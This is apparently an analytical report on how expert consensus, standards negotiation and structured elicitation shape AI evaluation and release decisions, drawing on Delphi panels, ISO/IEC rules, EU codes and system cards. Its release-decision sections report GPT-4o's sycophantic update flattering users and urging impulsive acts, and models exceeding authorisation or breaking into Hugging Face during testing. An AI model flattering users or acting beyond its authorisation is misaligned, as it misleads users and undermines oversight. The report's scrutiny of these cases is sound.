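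Choosing the model can also have the same effect as choosing the threshold. Suppose a developer promises to withhold a system if the expected number of ransomware attempts exceeds 50,000. On the figures in the table, the developer could release the system if it relied on the GPT panel, but not if it relied on the Claude panel. At $11 a run, the developer could try many models, roles and wordings and publish only the most convenient result. Developers should therefore commit to these choices in advance, as they should with a consensus rule, and report every run. An outside body should also choose at least some of the models.

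### What simulated panels can be used for

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes both concern about the lack of validation for simulated experts and strong interest in finding out whether they could replace human ones. It recommends using simulated experts only within a structured process such as Delphi.

The safest use of a simulated panel is to test a questionnaire before human experts see it. The panel can reveal ambiguous questions within minutes, and a bad answer does little harm at that stage. Organisers can also use it to generate objections and suggest missing items, provided they don't treat a lack of suggestions as evidence that nothing is missing.

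Simulated panels can also supply provisional estimates, especially of probabilities close to a known baseline, for risk models with hundreds of factual quantities. Human experts could concentrate on the quantities that affect the result most, and on open-ended counts and long-range forecasts, where simulated panels have been least reliable. Organisers could rerun the simulation with new evidence between human panels to see which estimates need review.

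For any of these uses, organisers should run several different models and publish the first-round answers. Lorenz and Fritz consider the spread of first-round answers and disagreement between models better signs of uncertainty than the final spread. Organisers should not count simulated panellists' votes with human votes, since ten roles played by one model could outvote six people while adding little more than one opinion.

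## Standards negotiated by governments, companies and standards bodies

Governments and companies usually agree on standards by negotiating a text, not by running a Delphi study. Unlike Delphi panellists, negotiators know each other's names and employers and usually represent an institution. Under some rules they can also block a text until it is changed, whereas a Delphi panellist's objection only lowers the percentage of panellists who agree. An institution is more likely to follow a standard that its representative accepted. But the representative may have accepted a clause for reasons unrelated to its merits, such as a concession elsewhere in the text.

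### Consensus without a percentage

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish technical standards for many industries, including AI. Their joint directives define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests" (ISO/IEC, 2024). A committee must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

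The committee's leaders judge whether a draft meets this definition. They decide case by case which interests are "concerned" and whether the objectors are an important part of those interests. Opposition counts as sustained only if the objectors state it at a minuted meeting and maintain it. The leaders must then try in good faith to resolve it, but they don't have to succeed. ISO/IEC stress that sustained opposition is not a veto, although objectors can appeal.

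In the earlier invented panel, fourteen of twenty experts wanted testers to publish every prompt, but four of the five developers did not. Under a rule of "at least 70%", the practice passes without any discussion with the developers. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the chair could treat the developers as an important interest and look for wording they can accept, such as an exception for secret test questions. If they stop objecting, there is consensus, even if none of them likes the result. If they still object, the chair can record their opposition and continue. A small group can therefore have more influence than its share of the vote, but only if the chair considers it an important interest.

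National standards bodies then vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from countries that participate actively in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating countries vote, 20 for and 10 against, the draft meets the two-thirds requirement but fails because a third of the votes are against it. Blocking a standard therefore takes more than one country, but not a majority.

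Negative votes without technical reasons do not count. If four of the ten opponents give none, the result becomes 20 to 6, and the draft passes with only 23% of the votes against it. This rule discourages lazy or purely political objections, but it suits disputes about facts better than disputes about values. A country that considers a risk intolerable may struggle to express that as a technical reason.

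The experts who draft the text in working groups are supposed to act in a personal capacity, not as official representatives of the bodies that appointed them. But ISO/IEC recommend that they stay in close contact with those bodies. It must be hard for colleagues to tell when an expert is speaking for an employer or a government.

### What ten governments could agree on

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members met in San Diego in December 2025, with representatives of industry and technical organisations. In February 2026, the members published eight areas of agreement and five open questions.

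According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, members agreed that evaluators should have clear objectives, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, choose settings that suit the purpose, check the quality of their results and report each evaluation separately. They also agreed that evaluators should make the main findings understandable to non-specialists, estimate uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. Few people would object to these principles, but disagreement appeared over the details, as it did among the experts who supported thresholds without setting their values. Members called report templates an effective way to support transparency, but participants could not agree on how flexible the templates should be.

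The American account is more open about national interests. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a "preliminary consensus" that reflects many of the efforts of the institute's own AI centre, and says the centre will continue to advocate for US interests in the Network.

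Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first detailed guidance, *Best Practice*, in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It builds on a NIST draft and repeatedly refers readers to that draft, though it also uses British and Singaporean guidance. A first draft can influence what a group later agrees on, so the other members may have adopted much of NIST's approach because it was good, because it was already written, or both.

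The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It is much more specific than the February list. Evaluators should score every model by the same criteria, check AI graders against human judgements on a representative sample, keep full logs and report any sign that a model recognised it was being tested.

Evaluators should also choose prompts and settings using different questions from those used for the final score. The Network suggests 70–80% of the questions for this tuning and 20–30% for the final score. The split stops evaluators from choosing settings that happen to suit the final questions, but it makes the score less precise. If a benchmark has 200 questions and evaluators reserve 50 for the final score, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 7 points for all 200. In a footnote, the Network calls the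 percentages a rule of thumb and explains that the absolute number of tuning questions is usually what matters. Evaluators with a very large benchmark can therefore tune on a smaller share and keep more questions for the final score.

The guidance is sometimes inconsistent about how strongly it recommends a practice. In one place, evaluators "should consider" a small trial before the main test, and in another they "should begin" with small runs. An evaluator who considers a trial and decides against it has still followed the first wording. The difference matters because small trials were one of the practices on which the Evals-consensus panel disagreed.

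### What the Network left out

The Network excluded the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. It also excluded tests of safeguards, AI agents, expert-level abilities, and a model's tendency to behave in certain ways. Finally, it excluded studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, and the emerging field of open-world evaluations. The excluded topics include much of what a developer needs to know before releasing a dangerous model.

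The Network explains that new evaluators will probably run automated tests first, and that other publications cover some of the excluded topics. That is reasonable, but it also means that the members agreed on one of the easier parts of evaluation. The guidance does not show whether they tried to agree on the harder parts.

Individual institutes took up most of February's open questions in their own posts. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises several of these posts.

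| Open question in February 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Should evaluators use "risk models", which explain how a measured ability could lead to harm? | The EU AI Office wrote a post on a related subject |
| What should evaluators with limited resources prioritise? | The French institute advised starting from the decision the test will inform; the Network still calls the question open |
| What information should evaluators share? | The Canadian institute recommended transparency by default, with exceptions for dangerous details |
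| How flexible should report templates be? | The Canadian institute wanted them flexible enough to cover different issues |
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems? | The Singaporean institute proposed methods; the Network plans further work on agents |

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government department ISED, one institute warns that overly rigid reporting could encourage gaming or limit innovation. The post doesn't commit the other nine members. A member that wanted a fixed template could accept the warning and still disagree about when reporting becomes too rigid.

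### STREAM and its 23 experts

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for benchmarks that measure whether an AI model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Three lead authors each extended an earlier checklist independently, then compared and merged their drafts. They asked 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies for comments and revised the text. Finally, five people used a nearly finished version to score two companies' reports, and the authors clarified the wording after their feedback.

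The 23 experts consulted on STREAM had a quite different role from a Delphi panel. McCaslin and colleagues describe no vote, consensus rule or second round in which the experts judged the revised text, so the consultation doesn't mean that all 23 endorsed STREAM. The team removed or adapted criteria that advisers considered too sensitive to publish, and made changes to avoid burdening companies. Their account of the method doesn't identify those criteria, so readers can't judge whether STREAM lost anything important.

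STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Companies should explain what threat a test concerns, how the test was built and graded, how they got the model to perform at its best, how the model scored, how people or another baseline scored, and what they concluded. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

For example, a company should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before the test. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level laboratory skills, because human novices score 60% on the same multiple-choice questions. A higher score is only minor evidence of danger and requires further testing. Readers can then check whether the company followed its own rule.

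Companies should also report how much human graders agreed and any notable disagreement over what the results mean. Few standards in this field include such a direct request for dissent. A company that can't publish a sensitive detail can give it to an independent body, which publicly attests to what it has seen.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A company could get full marks by describing a badly flawed test in detail, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the STREAM score to judge whether a model is safe. This narrow scope probably made the standard easier to write, since experts who disagree about which test results are safe can still agree that a company should publish them.

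### How three company reports compared

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the comparison measures their ordinary practice rather than their compliance with STREAM. Reed and colleagues chose the reports partly because they were unusually detailed.

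Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight were met fully. (There are 23 criteria instead of 28 presumably because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading.) No report came close to meeting 16 for any single test. The best result for o3 was 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies could therefore improve a lot by copying each other's practices.

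No report met the other seven criteria. None included an example question from a benchmark, full details of how testers got the best performance from the model, or concrete results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have overlooked these items or omitted them for practical reasons, such as security and commercial secrecy.

One of their examples shows why such details matter. OpenAI tested o3 on virology questions with one correct choice each, and it scored 59%, the same as the older o1. The benchmark's creators later used a harder version, in which models had to find every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, an improvement that the first test did not show.

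A second example is less convincing. Google DeepMind hadn't compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on three others. But on the virology test, the experts had answered a harder version than the model did, which makes the model look better than it should.

The scoring required judgement. Two of the three authors independently assessed most of the tests, then all three discussed the disagreements and settled a few by majority vote. Only one author made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. The authors sent their conclusions to the companies for comment before finalising them. Their description of the procedure gives no figure for how often the assessors agreed, although STREAM's criteria call for companies to report such figures. All three authors had helped to write STREAM, so outsiders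 might interpret its criteria differently.

### Agreement among companies only

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, prepared its *Issue Brief* on early best practices by interviewing safety experts at its member companies and holding workshops with them. It included outside feedback "where possible". The brief recommends using subject experts, testing whole systems as well as models, trying several wordings of a prompt, and testing both normal use and deliberate attacks.

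These are sensible practices, but the wording becomes much softer where companies have more to lose. For example, evaluators "should consider" whether to measure absolute risk or marginal risk, which is the extra risk compared with existing tools such as web search. A developer could choose whichever makes its product look safer and still follow the advice. Some flexibility is justified because, as the Forum points out, absolute levels may matter more for harmful bias. But a stricter text could have specified which measure to use for which harm.

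The Forum also recommends a "nuanced approach" to transparency, because published questions can help attackers or end up in training data. It suggests publishing some questions and keeping the rest hidden. STREAM takes a similar approach but requires at least one example question, partly hidden if necessary, so readers can check whether a company complied. The two documents may differ because of who took part in writing each one, or just because the Forum aimed to offer preliminary thinking.

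### How negotiated text gains legal force

The EU's AI Act imposes general duties, and codes of practice and harmonised standards spell out how companies can meet them. OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) describes the code for general-purpose models as a co-regulatory instrument, developed with many stakeholders in a process led by the EU's AI Office. The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. It had been due in May, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of such models, while the safety and security chapter is only for providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk".

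Companies must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and a company that opts out of a chapter loses that benefit for the chapter. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in another way. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* points out that following the Code does not guarantee compliance with the law. Meta refused to sign, according to *AI Act* by the French law firm UGGC Avocats. The Code had 29 signatories by February 2026, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026).

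The Code's safety chapter requires companies to show that their tests are reproducible and valid both under test conditions and beyond them. Regulators still have to decide how much evidence of validity is enough. Technical guidance like the Network's may influence that decision, though it is not legally binding.

Signatories may also disagree about what they agreed to. More than a year after the code was published, the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, released *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret a single commitment. The commitment requires companies to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report analyses the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and law, and the commitment's purpose. These are normal legal methods, but none of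 them requires asking what the drafters argued about. An objection that someone withdrew during the negotiations may therefore have no effect on how regulators read the text.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them as more demanding than their title suggested. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details about safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reports an open letter urging the EU to enforce the Code fully and build the capacity to verify companies' claims about themselves, including their evaluation results.

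Harmonised standards have a stronger legal effect. European standards organisations write them, and once the Commission publishes a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, reports the first such reference under the AI Act, to EN 18286:2026. This standard covers quality management for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. It concerns how a company organises its work, so following it doesn't show that a system has reached any particular test score.

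Slow standards can also delay the law. EU legislators postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the postponement allows time for the necessary standards and other support. Companies that dislike a rule may therefore benefit from a long negotiation, whether or not they cause it.

### One rule, before and after negotiation

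A rule in a sister code on marking AI-generated content changed between the first draft in December 2025 and the final version in June 2026. Six independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes transparency on AI content with landmark labelling Code*.

According to National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union*, the first draft required companies to add several layers of hidden marking, such as metadata and watermarks, in every case. The final text requires only one layer for systems in closed environments and for text that can't carry metadata. In other cases, a company may use a single or alternative technique if it can prove to the authorities that the technique is equally effective.

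The exceptions settle part of the problem on factual grounds, because a company can't attach metadata to text that can't carry it. The equivalence clause leaves the rest to the authorities, who will have to decide what counts as equally effective. A company that wanted one layer and a campaigner who wanted two could both accept the clause without agreeing, each expecting the authorities to take their side.

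The drafters also made several measures optional, including forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI generation in the content itself. They explained that the technology isn't mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements. Readers need this kind of explanation because they can check it and ask for the requirement back when the technology improves.

Even with both versions available, lawyers describe the change differently. National Law Review presents the final marking rule as more flexible. Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice* emphasises that the rule now treats no single technique as sufficient and therefore requires at least two layers "where necessary". Both descriptions can be accurate, but a reader could conclude that the rule had become looser or stricter depending on which description they read.

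### Objections that never reach the page

Comparing drafts of a standard shows what changed but rarely who wanted the change or why. Suppose a regulator first insists that companies publish all their test results, then accepts a summary. The regulator may have learned that the full results would help attackers, may have received a stricter incident-reporting clause in return, or may have run out of time. The publication requirement would be worded the same way in all three cases, but only in the first did the regulator find a reason to think a summary is better.

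A Delphi report with full ratings shows how much opposition remained. In a negotiated document, readers have to infer it from weaker clues, such as a list of exclusions, an open question or a verb like "consider". These clues can mislead, because drafters also use cautious wording when they all agree that the evidence is poor.

Better records of these negotiations often exist. ISO and IEC require committees to respond to every comment on a draft. After the main vote, the secretariat must produce a report with the result, the comments and its observations on each comment, but the rules don't require it to send this report to anyone except national standards bodies. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness about how organisations develop the EU's harmonised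 AI standards.

Standards bodies could publish each substantial objection alongside the final text, naming the institution that raised it and stating whether the drafters changed the text, persuaded the objector, or overruled the objection. Some representatives would speak less freely if they knew their objections would be published. Publishing the record only after adoption and letting institutions withhold security-sensitive details would reduce that problem while still showing readers what the negotiators disagreed about.

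## What release decisions show about the use of expert standards

An agreed standard affects a release only if the developer applies it and accepts the result. The main public record of whether this happened is the system card, the long safety report a company publishes with a new model. A typical card gives the test results and the company's conclusion, but not the reasoning that connects them.

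### From test result to decision

Leading developers have written frameworks for managing dangerous capabilities. As the Frontier Model Forum describes them, internal teams first test whether a model has reached a capability threshold. If it has, they add safeguards, check how well these work and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An advisory group may then review the case before executives decide. For instance, under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and company leadership makes the final decision, with board oversight.

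| Step | Where judgement enters | Who can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | How hard testers try to get the model's best performance | Testers who run further tests |
| Comparison with the threshold | Whether the results fit a threshold written in words | Whoever rewrites the threshold |
| Expert interpretation | Whether the model's weaknesses matter in practice | Colleagues or outside evaluators with contrary evidence |
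| Advisory group | Whether the safeguards are good enough | Executives |
| Executive decision | Whether the remaining risk is worth taking | The board, or a regulator with legal powers |

The comparison with the threshold is the only step that can be mechanical, and only if the threshold is a number. Later steps require much more judgement. According to the Forum, whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on the "broader risk landscape". An executive could therefore argue that withholding a model would prevent little harm because a rival has already released an equally dangerous one. That may be true, but testing the model itself cannot confirm it.

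Outside evaluators do not decide whether a model is released. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes their work as a complement to internal assessment, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes it as additional evidence for claims about a model. An expert on evaluation standards says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that tests inform the developer's decision. Most of the evidence also comes from the developers themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal.

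### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

The clearest case of a company overriding its experts is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

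OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before launching a model update. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The company launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

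Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was giving automated tests and A/B results more weight than the testers' judgement. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests use the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval through flattery will probably do well on such tests. The A/B tests therefore had the same error as the training, whereas the testers' unease did not come from user ratings.

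The testing OpenAI describes was informal and relied on "judgment and taste". OpenAI says "some" testers had doubts, which could mean two out of fifty or ten out of twenty. In a structured elicitation, it could have asked every tester separately, before anyone saw the A/B results, whether any behaviour should delay the launch and why. It would then have had a count and a list of reasons, and somebody might have identified the problem. But it might have launched anyway, since it already knew about the doubts.

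Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. This gives testers' doubts more weight but doesn't settle how much doubt is enough to block a launch, so the company still has to decide case by case. A firmer rule might delay any launch that a fifth of the testers object to, and require a written answer to each objection.

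### Mental-health tests before release

OpenAI also acknowledged in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its deployment process. It later added mental-health criteria to its baseline pre-release tests, after the work with more than 170 clinicians described earlier.

This case was more structured than the vibe checks because several clinicians judged the same answers. But grading answers is a separate task from setting a pass mark, and the clinicians' rate of agreement doesn't show who decided how many undesirable answers are acceptable. It also doesn't show whether the clinicians used Delphi or another fixed method to settle the criteria.

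A company can add a test to its baseline set without letting a failed result stop a launch. In 2025, for example, OpenAI distinguished "blocking" safety evaluations from others, such as tests for hallucination and deception, which it had used more to track progress.

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and its more restricted version, Fable 5, handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than before, but still released the model. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in Anthropic's own app, and planned to improve the training of later models. That may have been reasonable, but other companies that build products on the model write their own instructions, so their users wouldn't automatically benefit from the change.

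### Sixteen colleagues and a junior researcher

Anthropic has asked its own staff to judge whether a model could replace a junior researcher. The question matters because AI systems that can do research could speed up the development of more powerful ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) each include a staff survey on model use alongside automated tests of research skills.

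Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, exceeded the thresholds in some of those tests. In one task, the threshold was a 100-fold speedup of a computation. With an experimental setup, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup, above the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic associates with about 40 hours of expert work. According to a forum post, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff and on qualitative impressions to conclude that the model had not reached the next level of autonomy, ASL-4. The post credits Anthropic with being open about this "gray zone". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the release but thought the process was "breaking down" and not on track to give reliable answers about the next major model.

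Staff are a sensible panel in one respect, because they know what junior researchers at Anthropic do and can try the model on similar work, which few outsiders can. But there were only 16 of them. Even if all 16 answered no and were a random sample, up to 17% of their eligible colleagues could disagree, at 95% confidence. Colleagues also share information and assumptions, so their answers count as fewer than 16 independent judgements.

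Employees may own shares in the company or have friends waiting for the launch, which would bias them towards answering no. Pride in the model could bias them towards yes, so it is hard to tell which way the bias runs. Anchoring is also likely, because people who remember that the last model fell short may start from that answer and adjust too little. The wording is also vague, so one respondent may imagine the model working alone today, while another imagines it after three months of work on better tools.

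Follow-up interviews can bias a survey's results if organisers interview only the people who gave a particular answer. Suppose 3 of 16 people say yes, and the organisers check only whether those three understood the question. One of them may well have misread it, but if nobody checks whether any of the other 13 did too, the number of yes answers can only fall. Organisers should give everyone the same clarification, let them answer again anonymously and publish both sets of answers.

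Asking everyone the same question in a survey is a simple form of expert elicitation. A Delphi study also needs anonymous answers, feedback and a chance to revise, and the size of Anthropic's panel doesn't show whether the survey had any of these.

By September 2026, Anthropic was also reporting that its internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of its development work on a sustained basis. It is easier to check whether the pace has doubled than whether a model could replace a person, but someone still has to estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI.

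### Claude Opus 5.5 and the two weapons thresholds

That statement comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which the company released on 22 September. Anthropic also concluded that the model had reached the company's CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not CB-2. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new one. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

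Anthropic reached this conclusion largely by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. But the comparison relied on a judgement about Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic held "with some uncertainty", according to that model's *System Card* (2026), published three weeks earlier.

Anthropic has used similar comparisons before. It assessed Claude Opus 4.8 against its most capable model at the time, and Claude Opus 5 against Fable 5. Comparing models this way saves work and is sound if the models are alike. But any error in the reference judgement carries over to later models, and several modest improvements can add up to a large one.

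The reference judgement can also change after a release. Alignment risk is the risk that a model causes harm by pursuing unintended goals. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 relied partly on the company's earlier rating of Fable 5's alignment risk as "very low". By 1 September, Anthropic had raised that rating to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Such ratings are also imprecise, since two experts could both call a risk "low" when one means 0.1% and the other means 5%.

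The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the test results. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' documents, records a change to the CB-2 threshold in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The earlier version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. To meet the new version, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

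Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that could give such a team a lot of help without being able to replace a world-leading specialist would seem to meet the old description and not the new one. Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 because the model has limited ability to substitute for scarce expertise. The new wording could therefore have affected the result, though Opus 5.5 might not have reached the old threshold either.

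The executive summaries of these cards give Anthropic's judgements but do not explain how its experts combined their views or whether the company used a structured elicitation. Anthropic did seek an unusual second opinion on its wider assessment of risk by including Claude's own review of the argument about misalignment in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). As with simulated panels, a model may overlook the same things as the models it reviews.

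Anthropic also cites outside tests whose findings were consistent with its conclusion about AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days. METR (2026) says that the evaluation was unpaid, that Anthropic could review and edit the draft summary, and that METR approved the final text. METR was not trying to verify that the model complied with any Anthropic threshold, so "consistent" does not mean that METR confirmed compliance.

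### OpenAI's two Astra decisions

On 1 September 2026, in a post called *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Reaching the threshold therefore changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it.

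Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model sometimes did things it was not authorised to do.

OpenAI released a model with a critical capability and held back one with a behavioural fault. These decisions are compatible because a developer can keep a hacking tool away from most users, but restricting access helps much less if the model exceeds its instructions when trusted users run it. The second decision also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to let bad behaviour block a launch. OpenAI also had reason to be cautious because in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation.

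Neither the "Critical" label nor the report about GPT-6.1 Astra shows how OpenAI's experts reached their views. They may have followed a formal elicitation procedure, voted or argued in a meeting.

### Decisions that the public doesn't see

These cases are few, and outsiders know mostly what the companies chose to disclose about them. OpenAI explained its reasoning about GPT-4o because the update had failed publicly. Suppose testers doubt 20 of 100 updates, and four of those 20 turn out badly. Blocking all 20 would prevent four failures but delay 16 harmless updates. If companies publish explanations only after failures, readers will see the four cases in which the testers were right and none of the 16 in which they were wrong.

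Companies also select which test results to publish. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complains that Google mentioned many tests of Gemini 3 Pro without giving the results, and that Anthropic's much longer card did the same in several places. Even when results are public, readers may not know what result would have changed the release decision. Reed and colleagues found this gap in all three reports they scored.

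Governments can be just as secretive. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the United States has a framework for evaluating which advanced models companies can release, and that almost nobody knows what is in it. After a records request and a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy, the government handed over 132 pages, which by his account revealed the framework only "very partly".

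No one can observe what would have happened after a different decision, either. GPT-6.1 Astra might have caused serious damage or none. If nobody uses Opus 5.5 to develop a new weapon, Anthropic may have judged CB-2 correctly, its safeguards may have worked, or no capable attacker may have tried. Because luck affects outcomes so much, a record of the experts' reasons and disagreements at the time would usually be better evidence about a decision's quality than the outcome.

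### How companies respond to outside findings

Another way to study experts' influence is to start with their findings and look for a response. Stephen Casper and three co-authors did this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center published in November 2026. They collected 1,120 findings about advanced models from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 of these findings as adverse, meaning that they might indicate a safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks.

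Of 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) received no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A measure such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction counted as a response only if it was public and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding.

The 86% may therefore overstate the share of findings that companies ignored, because a company that fixed a flaw quietly or without crediting the evaluator counts as not having responded. It might have a good reason for silence, such as not wanting to advertise a weakness. The result is still useful because it shows how rarely outsiders can confirm that a finding made a difference.

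The researchers also had to decide which risks were significant and which responses were proportionate. If they were too strict in 30 of the 154 cases they counted as having no response, the share without one would fall from 86% to 69%, which is still a large majority. But some findings may have appeared only after a model's launch, so the study doesn't show how often outside evidence changes a release decision.

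Governments rarely took binding action on the findings either. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings (19%), and binding action for only one. They suggest formal rules for access, response, repair and follow-up, based on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and transport.

### What the evaluators asked for

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. One argument for embedding evaluators is that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

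More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September. They want evaluators to be independent, with full editorial control and no payment that depends on the findings. They ask for transparency about methods and terms, protection against retaliation, and the same access as a company's highly privileged employees.

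The remaining condition bears most directly on expert disagreement. The signatories ask companies to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to encourage them to share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from company employees'. If two evaluators considered a model safe and a third did not, readers could see the split and the reasons for it. This would resemble publishing the full ratings from a Delphi panel. However, the letter doesn't prescribe how to collect the views, and evaluators who work side by side may converge before writing anything down. They could guard against this by first recording their conclusions separately.

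Many signatories lead or work for evaluation organisations that would benefit from more access, and some also wrote the research that criticises current practice. Casper signed the letter and co-wrote the Belfer study. He also co-wrote *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which argues that evaluators often get too little access, information and time, and worked on *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which warns that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. The critics' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently, though they may well be right.

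Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine both companies' models and how the companies make safety decisions. Such an audit could establish whether executives followed their own experts' advice, information missing from almost all system cards.

### Disputes over independence and access

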